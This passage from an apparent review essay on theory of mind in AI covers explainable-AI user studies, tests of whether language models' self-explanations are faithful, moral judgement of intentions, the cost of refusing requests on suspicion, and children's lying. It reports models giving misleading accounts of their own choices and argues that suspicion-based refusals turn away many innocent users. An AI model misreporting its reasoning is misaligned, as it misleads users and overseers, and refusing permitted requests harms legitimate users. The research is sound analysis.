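Participants studied 25 images and then predicted the network's answer for eight new ones. Non-experts who had seen no explanations got 21.4% right, compared with 69.1% for those shown fault-lines and 72.1% for those shown fault-lines the system had chosen to suit them. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the fault-lines themselves. Choosing them to suit the user added three percentage points, or about a quarter of an image per person, and each group had only 12 people. It also added one to four points with experts and with two other networks, but those groups had two to five people each.

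However, CX-ToM may not be a strong test of user modelling. The system was trained with 15 people, and it mainly learned which alternatives users tend to find helpful for each class of image. This is closer to modelling users in general than to tracking what one person believes.

### Robots that explain while they learn

In these games the user learns about a machine whose aims are fixed. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the machines also learn what the user wants. The user commands three robot scouts that have to cross a dangerous area with four goals: saving time, exploring, collecting resources and investigating possible bombs. Only the user knows how important each goal is. The scouts propose routes and infer her priorities from which ones she accepts or rejects.

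The scouts do this in two steps. First, they assume she is more likely to accept a route if it serves her priorities. They model this with the same kind of formula for imperfect choices as Baker and colleagues. If she accepts a detour to a suspicious device, they conclude that bombs matter to her. Second, they assume she is trying to teach them. She knows they will learn from her reply, so she will tend to choose the one that brings their estimate closest to the truth. Her choice of one reply over the others therefore gives them further evidence of her priorities.

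Yuan and colleagues divided 135 students into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also got a brief reason for each route, such as that it saves time. The third got a full explanation, which included the route's drawbacks and how the scouts currently weighed the four goals. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the scouts' ranking of the goals scored 0.2 for agreement with the user's true priorities without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between brief and full was not significant.

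Explanations helped the scouts because a user who knows what they have misunderstood can correct it. The user's own understanding improved as well. Students who saw only proposals were no better at estimating the scouts' priorities at the end of the game than at the beginning, and full explanations helped more than brief ones. But the scouts modelled the user in the same way in all three groups, so the experiment shows the value of explaining to someone who can reply. It doesn't show how much of that value depended on theory of mind. (The groups didn't differ in how much they said they trusted the scouts.)

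The scouts' planner supplies the facts in an explanation, such as which goals a route serves, and the user's satisfaction ratings influence only the form, including how much the scouts repeat. This separation is worth copying because it prevents ratings from adding a reason that didn't come from the planner. Ratings can still make an explanation more pleasant or cause it to omit something.

### Whether anyone checked

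Most designers have not shown that their explanations are faithful. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, compared eight studies of theory of mind and robots, including the one with the scouts, with seven criteria from research on explainable AI. According to these criteria, an explanation should be:

- short
- believable
- available for every relevant case
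- faithful to the decision process
- stable when the input changes slightly
- consistent across similar cases
- practical to compute

All eight studies tested their robots or programs on people. Bauer and colleagues count this as assessing whether explanations are short and believable. None of the studies tested whether an explanation matched the system's actual reasoning.

A faithful explanation is sometimes hard to believe. Sakai and Nagai imagine a program that diagnoses influenza because the patient has a scraped knee. No reasonable adult would accept that explanation, even if the knee was an important basis for the diagnosis. A system that learns from its users' satisfaction would learn to mention the patient's joint pain instead. But the doctor needs to hear about the knee, because it shows that the diagnosis is worthless.

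People can introduce the same bias by hand. In *CX-ToM*, Akula and colleagues had no automatic way to filter out noisy features and fault-lines, so they manually removed the ones they considered noisy. Some of these were probably errors of the method, but others may have been strange features that the network really used.

Bauer and colleagues propose using theory of mind to determine what the user needs to know, and established techniques of explainable AI to make sure that the explanation reflects the robot's reasoning. For the latter, they suggest behaviour trees, which are diagrams of the conditions under which a robot takes each action, or forms of reinforcement learning designed to be explainable. This is sensible, and the scouts already work somewhat like this, but Bauer and colleagues have not built or tested such a system.

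The survey is also rougher than its table of ticks suggests. It counts any study with at least 100 participants as having assessed stability and consistency. A large sample makes a result more reliable, but it doesn't show whether a robot explains similar cases in similar ways. Some of the eight studies were also not mainly about explanation. For example, one tested whether people attribute mental states to robots that have no theory of mind.

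The verdict on faithfulness may be too harsh on Yuan and colleagues, who compared users' estimates of the scouts' priorities with those the scouts actually used in planning. The estimates became more accurate when the scouts explained themselves, which would be unlikely if the explanations had misreported the priorities. This check is indirect and covers what the scouts valued more than why they chose a particular route. Still, it shows that researchers can use one experiment to test both whether an explanation is true and whether people understand it.

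### Language models and their audiences

Researchers can look up the scouts' priorities in a list, but a language model has no such list, and its explanation is more text from the same network that produced the answer. It can easily rewrite that text for a child or a specialist. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022) hoped, in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, that theory of mind would make this kind of adaptation possible.

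Rewriting an explanation for an audience doesn't guarantee that it suits them. *ELI-Why* (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for three levels of education and asked people which level each answer seemed to be for. They chose the intended level only about half the time, when guessing would give a third. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a system wrote explanations of task plans for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts. Readers recognised the intended audience 49.8% of the time for construction plans and 62.4% for agricultural ones, but there were only five readers, all computer scientists. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives a robot a memory of its user so that it can shorten explanations of things the user already knows. The study measured whether the robot retrieved the right information and how much it shortened the explanations, but left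 the effect on users to later work.

These experiments don't test whether the explanations are faithful. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) tests this for one simple form of adaptation, the choice of language. The researchers asked models to explain decisions about non-English texts, either in English or in the language of the text. They then deleted the words that an explanation cited as evidence. If the model had relied on those words, its decision should change or become less certain. Explanations in English tended to be more plausible, but by this test they were often less faithful. So an English speaker who asks for an explanation she can read may get one that is more convincing but less accurate.

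### Whether models describe their own reasoning

Researchers can test only indirectly whether a model's explanation is faithful, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Nobody has a set of perfectly faithful explanations to use as training examples, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to be more faithful using constructed one-word explanations, chosen because they were more faithful than the models' own.

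A promising test resembles the measures of justified trust. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same. Mayne and colleagues had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

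gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation removes a fifth of their errors, so the gain is 20%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The gain was 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained information about its behaviour. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

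One of these came from GPT-5.2. The model had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation would lead a user to think that it avoids intervening, but its two choices fit a preference for saving women much better. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

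Most misleading explanations don't seem to be attempts to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading about the role of education and occupation than about the role of sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. The models they tested are about a year old, but newer ones don't necessarily explain themselves more faithfully, because faithfulness did not clearly increase with size among the proprietary models.

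*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that language models have no access to the processes that generate their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which a change of wording altered what models reported about their own state, even though the state had not changed.

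Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the strongest form of this view. They compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models' explanations contain some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. It doesn't show that the explanations describe the steps by which the models reached their answers, because someone can describe her habits accurately without knowing what causes them.

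The observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people and older models. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question such as "Do all birds fly?" and predicted its answer to a variation such as "Do some birds fly?". Their predictions were more accurate when they could also read the model's explanation.

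Someone who can predict a model's next answer may still not notice that its present answer is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant change. In X-ToM's terms, people relied more on the system where it succeeded but were no better at expecting it to fail.

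A system that models its user could try to close this gap by telling them about the weaknesses they are most likely to overlook. Designers would have to reward it when users correctly expect it to fail, because it won't learn to do this from ratings of how clear or satisfying its explanations are. Akula and colleagues measured whether users correctly expected failures in *X-ToM*, but left this out of the reward.

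## Moral judgement and the reading of intentions

Cuzzolin and colleagues say theory of mind would help machines make ethical decisions. They hardly argue for this, but there is a good argument for it, which is that many moral rules depend on mental states. To deceive someone is to try to make her believe something false. A patient consents to an operation only if she understands what the surgeon will do and agrees to it. A promise has to offer something the other person wants, or it is more like a threat. A driver who runs someone over commits murder if he meant to kill, and may have had an accident if he didn't. A system that can't represent what people believe and want can't tell when such rules apply, so it can't reliably follow them.

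### Misleading people with true sentences

Honesty is the clearest case. Suppose a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house floods, and she answers that it hasn't flooded once since she took it on. That is true, but she took it on last week, and the cellar was flooded all winter. A program that compared her sentence with the facts would find nothing wrong. To detect that she is misleading the buyer, it would have to predict what he will conclude, which depends on what he already knows. A buyer who has read the flood records, for example, won't be fooled. The honesty rule for planners has the same weakness.

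Many other duties require no such reading. A car can keep to the speed limit and brake for anyone in the road without knowing what they want, and a payroll program can pay everybody on time. Designers can also have a machine check for a visible sign of a mental state instead of inferring the state itself. Hospitals use such a sign when they ask patients to sign a consent form. A machine can easily check for a signature, though some patients sign without understanding what they have agreed to.

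Designers can work out in advance what users will believe, so the system doesn't have to. If they expect users to mistake a chatbot for a person, they can make it introduce itself as a machine. This works as long as the designers can foresee the misunderstandings, which they can't do for a system that answers any question users ask.

Some moral theories give intentions a smaller role. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their effects, typically hold that intentions matter for blame but not for whether an action is wrong, as May (2014) explains in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*. A consequentialist machine could decide what to do without working out what anyone intended, but it would still need theory of mind to predict whether its actions would frighten, disappoint or mislead people.

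The argument therefore holds for machines that talk freely with people, but not for many machines with narrower tasks. It also shows only that honesty requires theory of mind, not that theory of mind is enough for honesty, since a dishonest estate agent also has to know what the buyer will conclude.

### The powder in the coffee

People rely heavily on mental states when they judge each other. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested this with stories that separately varied what a person believed and what happened. In one, Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee.

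| Grace thinks the powder is | It is really | Her friend | Most people's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Poison | Dies | Wrong |
| Poison | Sugar | Lives | Wrong |
| Sugar | Poison | Dies | Permissible |
| Sugar | Sugar | Lives | Permissible |

The outcome had some influence, but Grace's belief had much more. In the third row Grace, like Sally, has a false belief, and anyone who overlooks it will take her for a murderer. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it called Mary's purchase of the mouldy crisps unreasonable.

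In a 2008 study by Fiery Cushman, which May describes, intentions influenced judgements of wrongness more than they influenced blame and punishment, for which outcomes were relatively more important. This is evidence that a wish to blame Grace isn't the only reason people call the failed poisoning wrong. Intentions matter less for some kinds of wrongdoing. People tend to condemn incest even when the couple don't know they are related, but they don't tend to condemn accidental harm.

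Young and colleagues also measured activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about others' beliefs. It responded to all four kinds of story, and most strongly to failed attempts at harm. Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes to the judgement, so Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, interfered with the area by applying a magnetic field to the scalp.

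Volunteers received 25 minutes of magnetic stimulation before reading the stories in one experiment, and half-second bursts at the moment of judgement in another. MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* gives the example of a man who lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe. She gets across unharmed, and the volunteers rate his action from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). Stimulation made people judge such failed attempts at harm more leniently, while stimulation of a nearby area made almost no difference. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* reports that a weak electric current can also change the role of beliefs in moral judgement.

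These experiments are good evidence that people use theory of mind to reach moral judgements. But Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that stimulation biases people's judgements without completely reversing them, and that people also consider things like a person's previous record and the constraints he was under.

People seem to give less weight to the distinction between harm that someone intends as a means and harm that he only foresees. In a study of several thousand people that May discusses, 85% approved of diverting a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but only 12% approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the train. Pushing the man uses him as a means of saving the five, but it is also a physical attack. In two further cases, the only physical act was throwing a switch. Approval was 56% when the plan needed a man's body to stop the train, and 72%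 when a heavy object behind him would have stopped it anyway. Some later experiments found no difference between these two cases. If a machine is supposed to judge as people do, getting someone's beliefs right is therefore more important than classifying his plan precisely.

### When the outcome colours the intention

Moral judgement also influences how people read intentions. In a 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable plan that he knows will harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment either way. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. When the plan helps the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most people say he didn't help it intentionally.

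In both versions, the chairman has the same information and wants only the profit, so the difference in people's answers must come from whether the side effect is good or bad. This is a problem if we then use his intention to decide how much to blame him, because the harm counts twice, once directly and once through its influence on what we think he intended.

Street points out that a language model with the same tendency would agree with people more often, which could be desirable on some views of alignment. But most legal systems tie guilt closely to intention. She suggests that as models take on more responsibility, we may want to hold them to a more objective standard than we hold ourselves to.

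People may not be mistaken about the chairman, because in ordinary speech "intentionally" may cover harm caused knowingly, even when the harm wasn't the aim. A machine could avoid this dispute by answering narrower questions: what the chairman knew, what he was trying to achieve, and whether he would have gone ahead without the side effect. The answers are the same in both versions. Whoever assigns blame can then state openly how much the harm adds to it.

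### Intentions as language models read them

Early chatbots gave extreme answers to Knobe's story. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 answered in every run that the chairman deserved "a lot of blame" for the harmful side effect. In 516 of 520 runs, it answered that he deserved "a lot of praise" for the helpful one, although he hadn't cared about it.

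Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked where this tendency comes from. They used 80 stories in which someone knowingly causes a side effect he doesn't care about. In one, Bill rushes out a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. Half of the side effects were good and half were bad. Models rated how intentional each one was, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared models trained only to predict text with fine-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. The gap in the table is the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

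| | Gap before fine-tuning | Bad side effects, after | Good side effects, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures come from 22 people who rated 20 of the stories, so they allow only a rough comparison. But fine-tuning clearly widened the gap in every model. If we want machines to meet a stricter standard than people, the training that makes them agree with people may hinder this.

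Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the gap in the first three models by replacing the activity at a single layer of the fine-tuned model with activity from the earlier version. Activity at one layer carries the results of all the layers before it, so the procedure amounts to running the earlier version up to that layer and the fine-tuned one afterwards. Their description of this as a surgical removal of the bias therefore seems too generous. A small gap also doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that gave every story a 5 would have no gap. Average performance on four standard tests hardly changed, but Mistral lost almost ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

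Models can also miss a moral difference that depends on one word. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 70B. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones. The models rated the two campaigns about equally.

These models are all old now, but Wu and Shi (2026) found in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that current ones also interpret motives differently from people. In their main story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest and a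 wish to harm.

When Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models released in 2026 all rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and rated his self-interest and wish to harm lower. The difference was more striking in free-text answers about motives in a similar story set at an insurance company. People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what the employee did. The open model Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%. When a sentence in the story gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. So the model can attribute malice but rarely does so without a stated reason.

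A model might detect malice in Bauer but give a polite answer that omits it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained linear probes on Gemma's internal activity, using short texts that state a person's motive outright. They put the probes' readings and Gemma's own ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. The table gives the results for the version in which Bauer reports the fraud to his clinic.

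| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The differences for the two selfish motives were not significant, so there is no sign that Gemma's answers left out selfish motives it represented internally. But its answers included considerably more duty and concern for others than the probes could find. Wu and Shi infer that different remedies are needed. Developers might correct the exaggerated virtue by adjusting the model's answers, but merely training it to mention malice more often would produce answers that don't match what it represents. But the probes detect only one kind of internal signal, and the researchers could not look inside the Claude models.

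A charitable reading is not necessarily wrong either. Bauer is fictional, so there is no fact about his motives, and people who suspect one whistleblower in ten of malice may be too cynical. But the result shows that a model's judgements about who behaved well can match people's while its judgements about why differ. Wu and Shi found in earlier work that five models ranked Bauer's moral character in the four versions as people did, although the models' judgements of his motives were different.

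A model's judgement of a person also may not affect its decisions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated how responsible patients were for their own harmful behaviour. Their average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for humans, but the models did not act on these ratings in healthcare decisions, which many hospitals would probably prefer.

### Refusing on suspicion

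The most direct practical use of reading intentions is to refuse harmful requests. Street suggests that a model might decline to say which compounds produce a certain chemical, or which knot is hardest to untie, if it infers that the user has malicious intentions. This is difficult because almost everyone who asks about knots has a harmless reason.

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and that the model reads intentions correctly 95% of the time, for malicious and innocent users alike. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious, and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 innocent requests, which is 49,995. The share of flagged users who are malicious is:

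95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.2%

If the model refuses everyone it flags, it turns away 526 innocent users for each malicious one. Moderate improvements in theory of mind would not solve this. The model could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 innocent users if even half of those it flags are to be malicious.

The reading is still informative, because a flag makes it about 19 times as likely that a user is malicious. Whether that justifies a refusal depends on what is at stake. Refusing a group of users is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it withholds:

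malicious users × harm per malicious user > innocent users × benefit per innocent user

There are 526 innocent users for each malicious one among those flagged, and about 190,000 among those not flagged. This gives three cases.

| Harm of helping one malicious user, compared with the benefit of helping one innocent user | Best response |
|---|---|
| Less than 526 times as great | Help everyone |
| Between 526 and 190,000 times as great | Refuse those flagged |
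| More than 190,000 times as great | Refuse everyone |

A question about knots probably belongs in the first row, and a request for instructions to make a nerve agent probably belongs in the last. The model's reading of the user's intentions matters only in the middle row. Even there, a refusal prevents harm only if a malicious user can't easily get the same answer elsewhere.

An accuracy of 95% is also optimistic, because malicious users write the very messages from which the model has to infer their intentions. Gemma rarely suspected malice until the story supplied a motive, and a careful poisoner won't supply one. Innocent people have no reason to be so careful. A crime writer who asks bluntly about poisons may look guilty because the subject is unpleasant, much as the chairman's side effect made him look as if he had meant it. (Neither experiment tested how models read their own users,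 so these are only plausible risks.)

### One answer for everyone who might ask

A model can instead choose a single answer for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Anthropic includes this policy in the constitution it published in 2026 for its Claude models. If a thousand people ask which painkillers are dangerous with alcohol, nearly all of them want to avoid the combination, and the rest could find the same information on the leaflet in the packet. The model should therefore answer, even though somebody may have bad intentions. With the invented numbers above, a model following this policy would help everyone unless the harm was about 10,000 times the benefit.

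Under this policy, the model doesn't have to accuse anyone, and its behaviour is easier to check. A researcher can send the message herself and see whether the answer suits the people who would normally send it, but she can't easily reconstruct a model's private suspicion about one user.

The policy still requires some theory of mind, because the model has to estimate what a group of people want. The group depends on how the message is worded. Someone who asks how to give her husband painkillers and alcohol without him noticing belongs to a much more worrying group than someone who asks whether the combination is safe. If a user says she is a nurse, the group includes nurses and people pretending to be nurses, and the model has to choose an answer acceptable for both.

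The two approaches become more alike as the model uses more context. If it considers the entire conversation and the user's earlier requests, the relevant group shrinks to people who would have written all of that. The share of malicious people in this group is the probability that this user is malicious, given that evidence. The remaining question is how much evidence the model should use. If it assesses each message separately, a user can divide a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions and get an answer to every one. Connecting the messages allows the model to detect the pattern, but requires it to track what each user might be planning.

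## Understanding others without caring about them

A system that reads intentions well may judge people's conduct accurately and still behave badly. Psychologists have studied whether theory of mind improves people's behaviour, mostly in children, who develop it at different speeds. Children with a stronger theory of mind tend to be slightly kinder, but also slightly better at lying.

### Small correlations with kindness and with lying

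*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve. Theory of mind had a positive but weak correlation (0.19) with prosocial behaviour, which is voluntary behaviour that benefits others, such as helping, cooperating and comforting. The correlation was similar whether the theory of mind tests were about thoughts or emotions.

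*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously. Theory of mind was about as closely related to lies that benefit others as to antisocial ones.

In *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024) included participants up to age 19 and also looked at empathy. They cite an earlier estimate for aggression as well. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A correlation of zero would give 50%.

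| Comparison | Correlation | Of children above average on the first, share above average on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, ages 2–12 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Theory of mind and lying, ages 2–14 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, ages 2–19 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Empathy and prosocial behaviour, ages 2–19 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Theory of mind and aggression | −0.08 | 47% |

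A teacher who used a theory of mind test to guess which children in her class were kinder than average would do only a little better than chance. She would do about as well at guessing which were better liars.

Qiu and colleagues call theory of mind a "neutral tool" and argue that children also need empathy before they will share or help. The higher correlation for empathy is weak evidence for this, because some of the studies relied on children describing themselves. A child who likes to think of herself as considerate may report both that she understands others and that she helps them. The correlation between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour was 0.28 when participants rated their own behaviour, 0.17 when teachers rated it, and 0.12 when parents did, though these differences could be due to chance.

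Results also vary between studies. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task, which they were free to refuse. Those with better theory of mind helped more if they were children but less if they were adolescents. Qiu and colleagues pooled many studies and found a positive correlation among adolescents, so the negative result may not be typical.

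### Teaching honest children to lie

To find out whether theory of mind changes how children behave, researchers have to improve it in some children and see whether their behaviour changes. A correlation isn't enough, because a child with many friends, for example, gets more practice both at understanding people and at being kind to them.

Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues did this in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game they used. A three-year-old hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the sweet was and took whatever was under the cup the child pointed to. The child could keep the sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup, and a child who won ten sweets could keep a favourite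 sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds.

Some of these children then had six training sessions on theory of mind. In one exercise, a pencil box turned out to contain something other than pencils, and the child had to work out what another person would expect to find in it. The other children had sessions on unrelated topics. Afterwards the trained children began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and the difference between the groups lasted for more than a month.

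The exercises with the pencil box didn't involve sweets or teach the children to lie. The children presumably wanted the sticker from the beginning, but most of them didn't realise they could make the experimenter believe something untrue. Theory of mind gave them a better way to pursue an aim they already had.

It is less clear which part of the training mattered. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were almost four. Two insights predicted how the children's lying developed: that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had a chance to find out. Understanding false beliefs, which is more advanced, did not predict it. The children in the sweet game may have needed only the insight about what people know.

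Better theory of mind can also lead to kinder lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a piece of crumpled paper. A researcher said she had chosen it personally and asked how they liked it. The study continued with 66 children who truthfully said they didn't. Half spent four weekly lessons discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the rest read stories about physical events.

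Two weeks after the lessons, the children received another bad present. They scored one point for saying they liked it and another for giving a plausible explanation. The trained group averaged 0.81 points and the others 0.21. After six months, the trained children had lost their advantage in theory of mind, and the difference in lying had disappeared too (0.38 against 0.44). We would expect this if better theory of mind had caused the extra lying, although the trained children had also written stories and done vocabulary exercises, which the others had not.

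In the two experiments, similar training led children to tell opposite kinds of lie. Three-year-olds who misled the experimenter gained a sweet at his expense, while ten-year-olds who praised a garbage bag spared the giver's feelings. The lies differed because of what the children wanted and what the situation rewarded. Empathy without theory of mind may not be enough either. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which training increased children's empathy but did not lead them to tell more kind lies.

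### Bullies and psychopaths

Some people use a good understanding of others to hurt them. In one of the studies of ringleader bullies that Street cites, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham tested 193 children aged seven to ten on stories about characters' thoughts and feelings. The ringleaders scored higher than their followers and victims. This skill is useful to a ringleader, who has to know what will humiliate a victim and what will make the others join in. But it may not be what makes a child a bully. Monks (2000) found that younger bullies did not have superior theory of mind. They tended to be physically strong and socially rejected.

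Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. In a 1996 study, James Blair and colleagues gave prisoners with and without psychopathy stories like those in Gao and colleagues' lessons, and the two groups explained the characters' behaviour about equally well. The prisoners with psychopathy could therefore understand other people's minds despite lacking concern for them. However, some later studies have found this understanding somewhat impaired in people with psychopathy.

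A 2018 experiment by Lindsey Drayton and colleagues suggests, more precisely, that prisoners with strong psychopathic traits use theory of mind when they have a reason to, but not otherwise. Most people find it hard to ignore what somebody else can see, and it slows them down even when they only have to report what they see themselves. These prisoners showed less of this interference, though they could take the other person's perspective when the task required it. Language models in SimpleToM had a similar gap between what they could answer when asked and what they used unprompted, but the cause may be different.

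### What carries over to machines

None of these numbers applies to machines. Children who recognise that a friend is sad usually feel something about it, and they have parents who scold them and friends they might lose. These other influences may explain any link between theory of mind and kindness in children. A machine's aims come from its designers and its training, and could be better or worse than a child's.

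The studies still show that understanding others is not enough to make an agent treat them well. The training with the pencil box taught honest children to cheat an experimenter out of sweets, and psychopaths who understand people can exploit them. We can't learn from these cases how often a capable machine would behave badly, or whether training could reliably give it good aims. We need evidence from machines to answer those questions.

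### The robot with a minus sign

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a small robot that Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built in 2014, which simulates the consequences of its possible actions before choosing one. It shared a space containing a simulated hole with a second robot, which stood in for a person. If the simulation showed the second robot about to fall in, the first left its route to intercept it. It succeeded in every trial with one robot to save. With two in danger, it sometimes switched back and forth between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither.

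The robot has only a very basic theory of mind, because it predicts where someone will go without representing what she believes about the hole. But its design separates prediction from values, since the simulation predicts what will happen and a different rule scores how good that would be.

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated a consequence of this separation in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They imagine someone playing a shell game, in which she has to guess which cup a swindler has hidden a ball under. Her robot assistant can see the ball and stops her if she is about to choose wrongly. The researchers acted out a version of this with two humanoid robots, one playing the person, and then changed how the assistant scored the outcomes. One change made the assistant competitive, and another made it aggressive.

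The table shows how this works, with invented numbers for a game in which the robot can also take the prize.

| What the robot could do | Player's expected gain | Robot's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Point to the right cup | 10 | 0 |
| Point to the wrong cup | −10 | 0 |
| Take the prize itself | 0 | 10 |

A helpful robot chooses the action with the highest number in the player's column, so it points to the right cup. A competitive robot chooses the highest number in its own column and takes the prize. An aggressive robot puts a minus sign in front of the player's gain, so it points to the wrong cup. All three make the same predictions about what the player will do. Less accurate predictions would make a robot worse at both helping and harming her.

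Vanderelst and Winfield worry that unscrupulous manufacturers, careless users or hackers could make such a change. They conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse, and that the law has to. Language models have no single number that someone could reverse, so turning a helpful model into a hostile one may take more work. But the lack of such a number also makes them harder to check than the robot in the shell game, because an inspector can read the robot's scoring rule and see whether it contains a minus sign.

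### Kindness as an objective

One response is to build the missing motive into the system. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, thinks current training doesn't do this. Developers usually reward language models for answers that people rate highly, and Hewson argues that a model could learn to look kind this way while pursuing other goals. He proposes to make kindness itself the objective. A kind system, by his definition, acts so as to maximise the rewards of everyone it knows of:

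maximise, summed over every known person j: E[Rⱼ(now) + γRⱼ(next step) + γ²Rⱼ(the step after) + …]

Rⱼ is person j's reward, or roughly how good things are by her own standards. E is the expected value, which is used because the system can't be sure what will happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now.

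The system needs theory of mind because it can't observe anyone's reward and has to estimate it. Hewson's design for a language model has one module that predicts text and another that decides what to say, and the two share layers. The predicting module is not rewarded for pleasant predictions, which should keep it impartial. The model first learns to predict its own behaviour. Then it practises taking the other side of a conversation, which in text requires little more than swapping the speakers' names.

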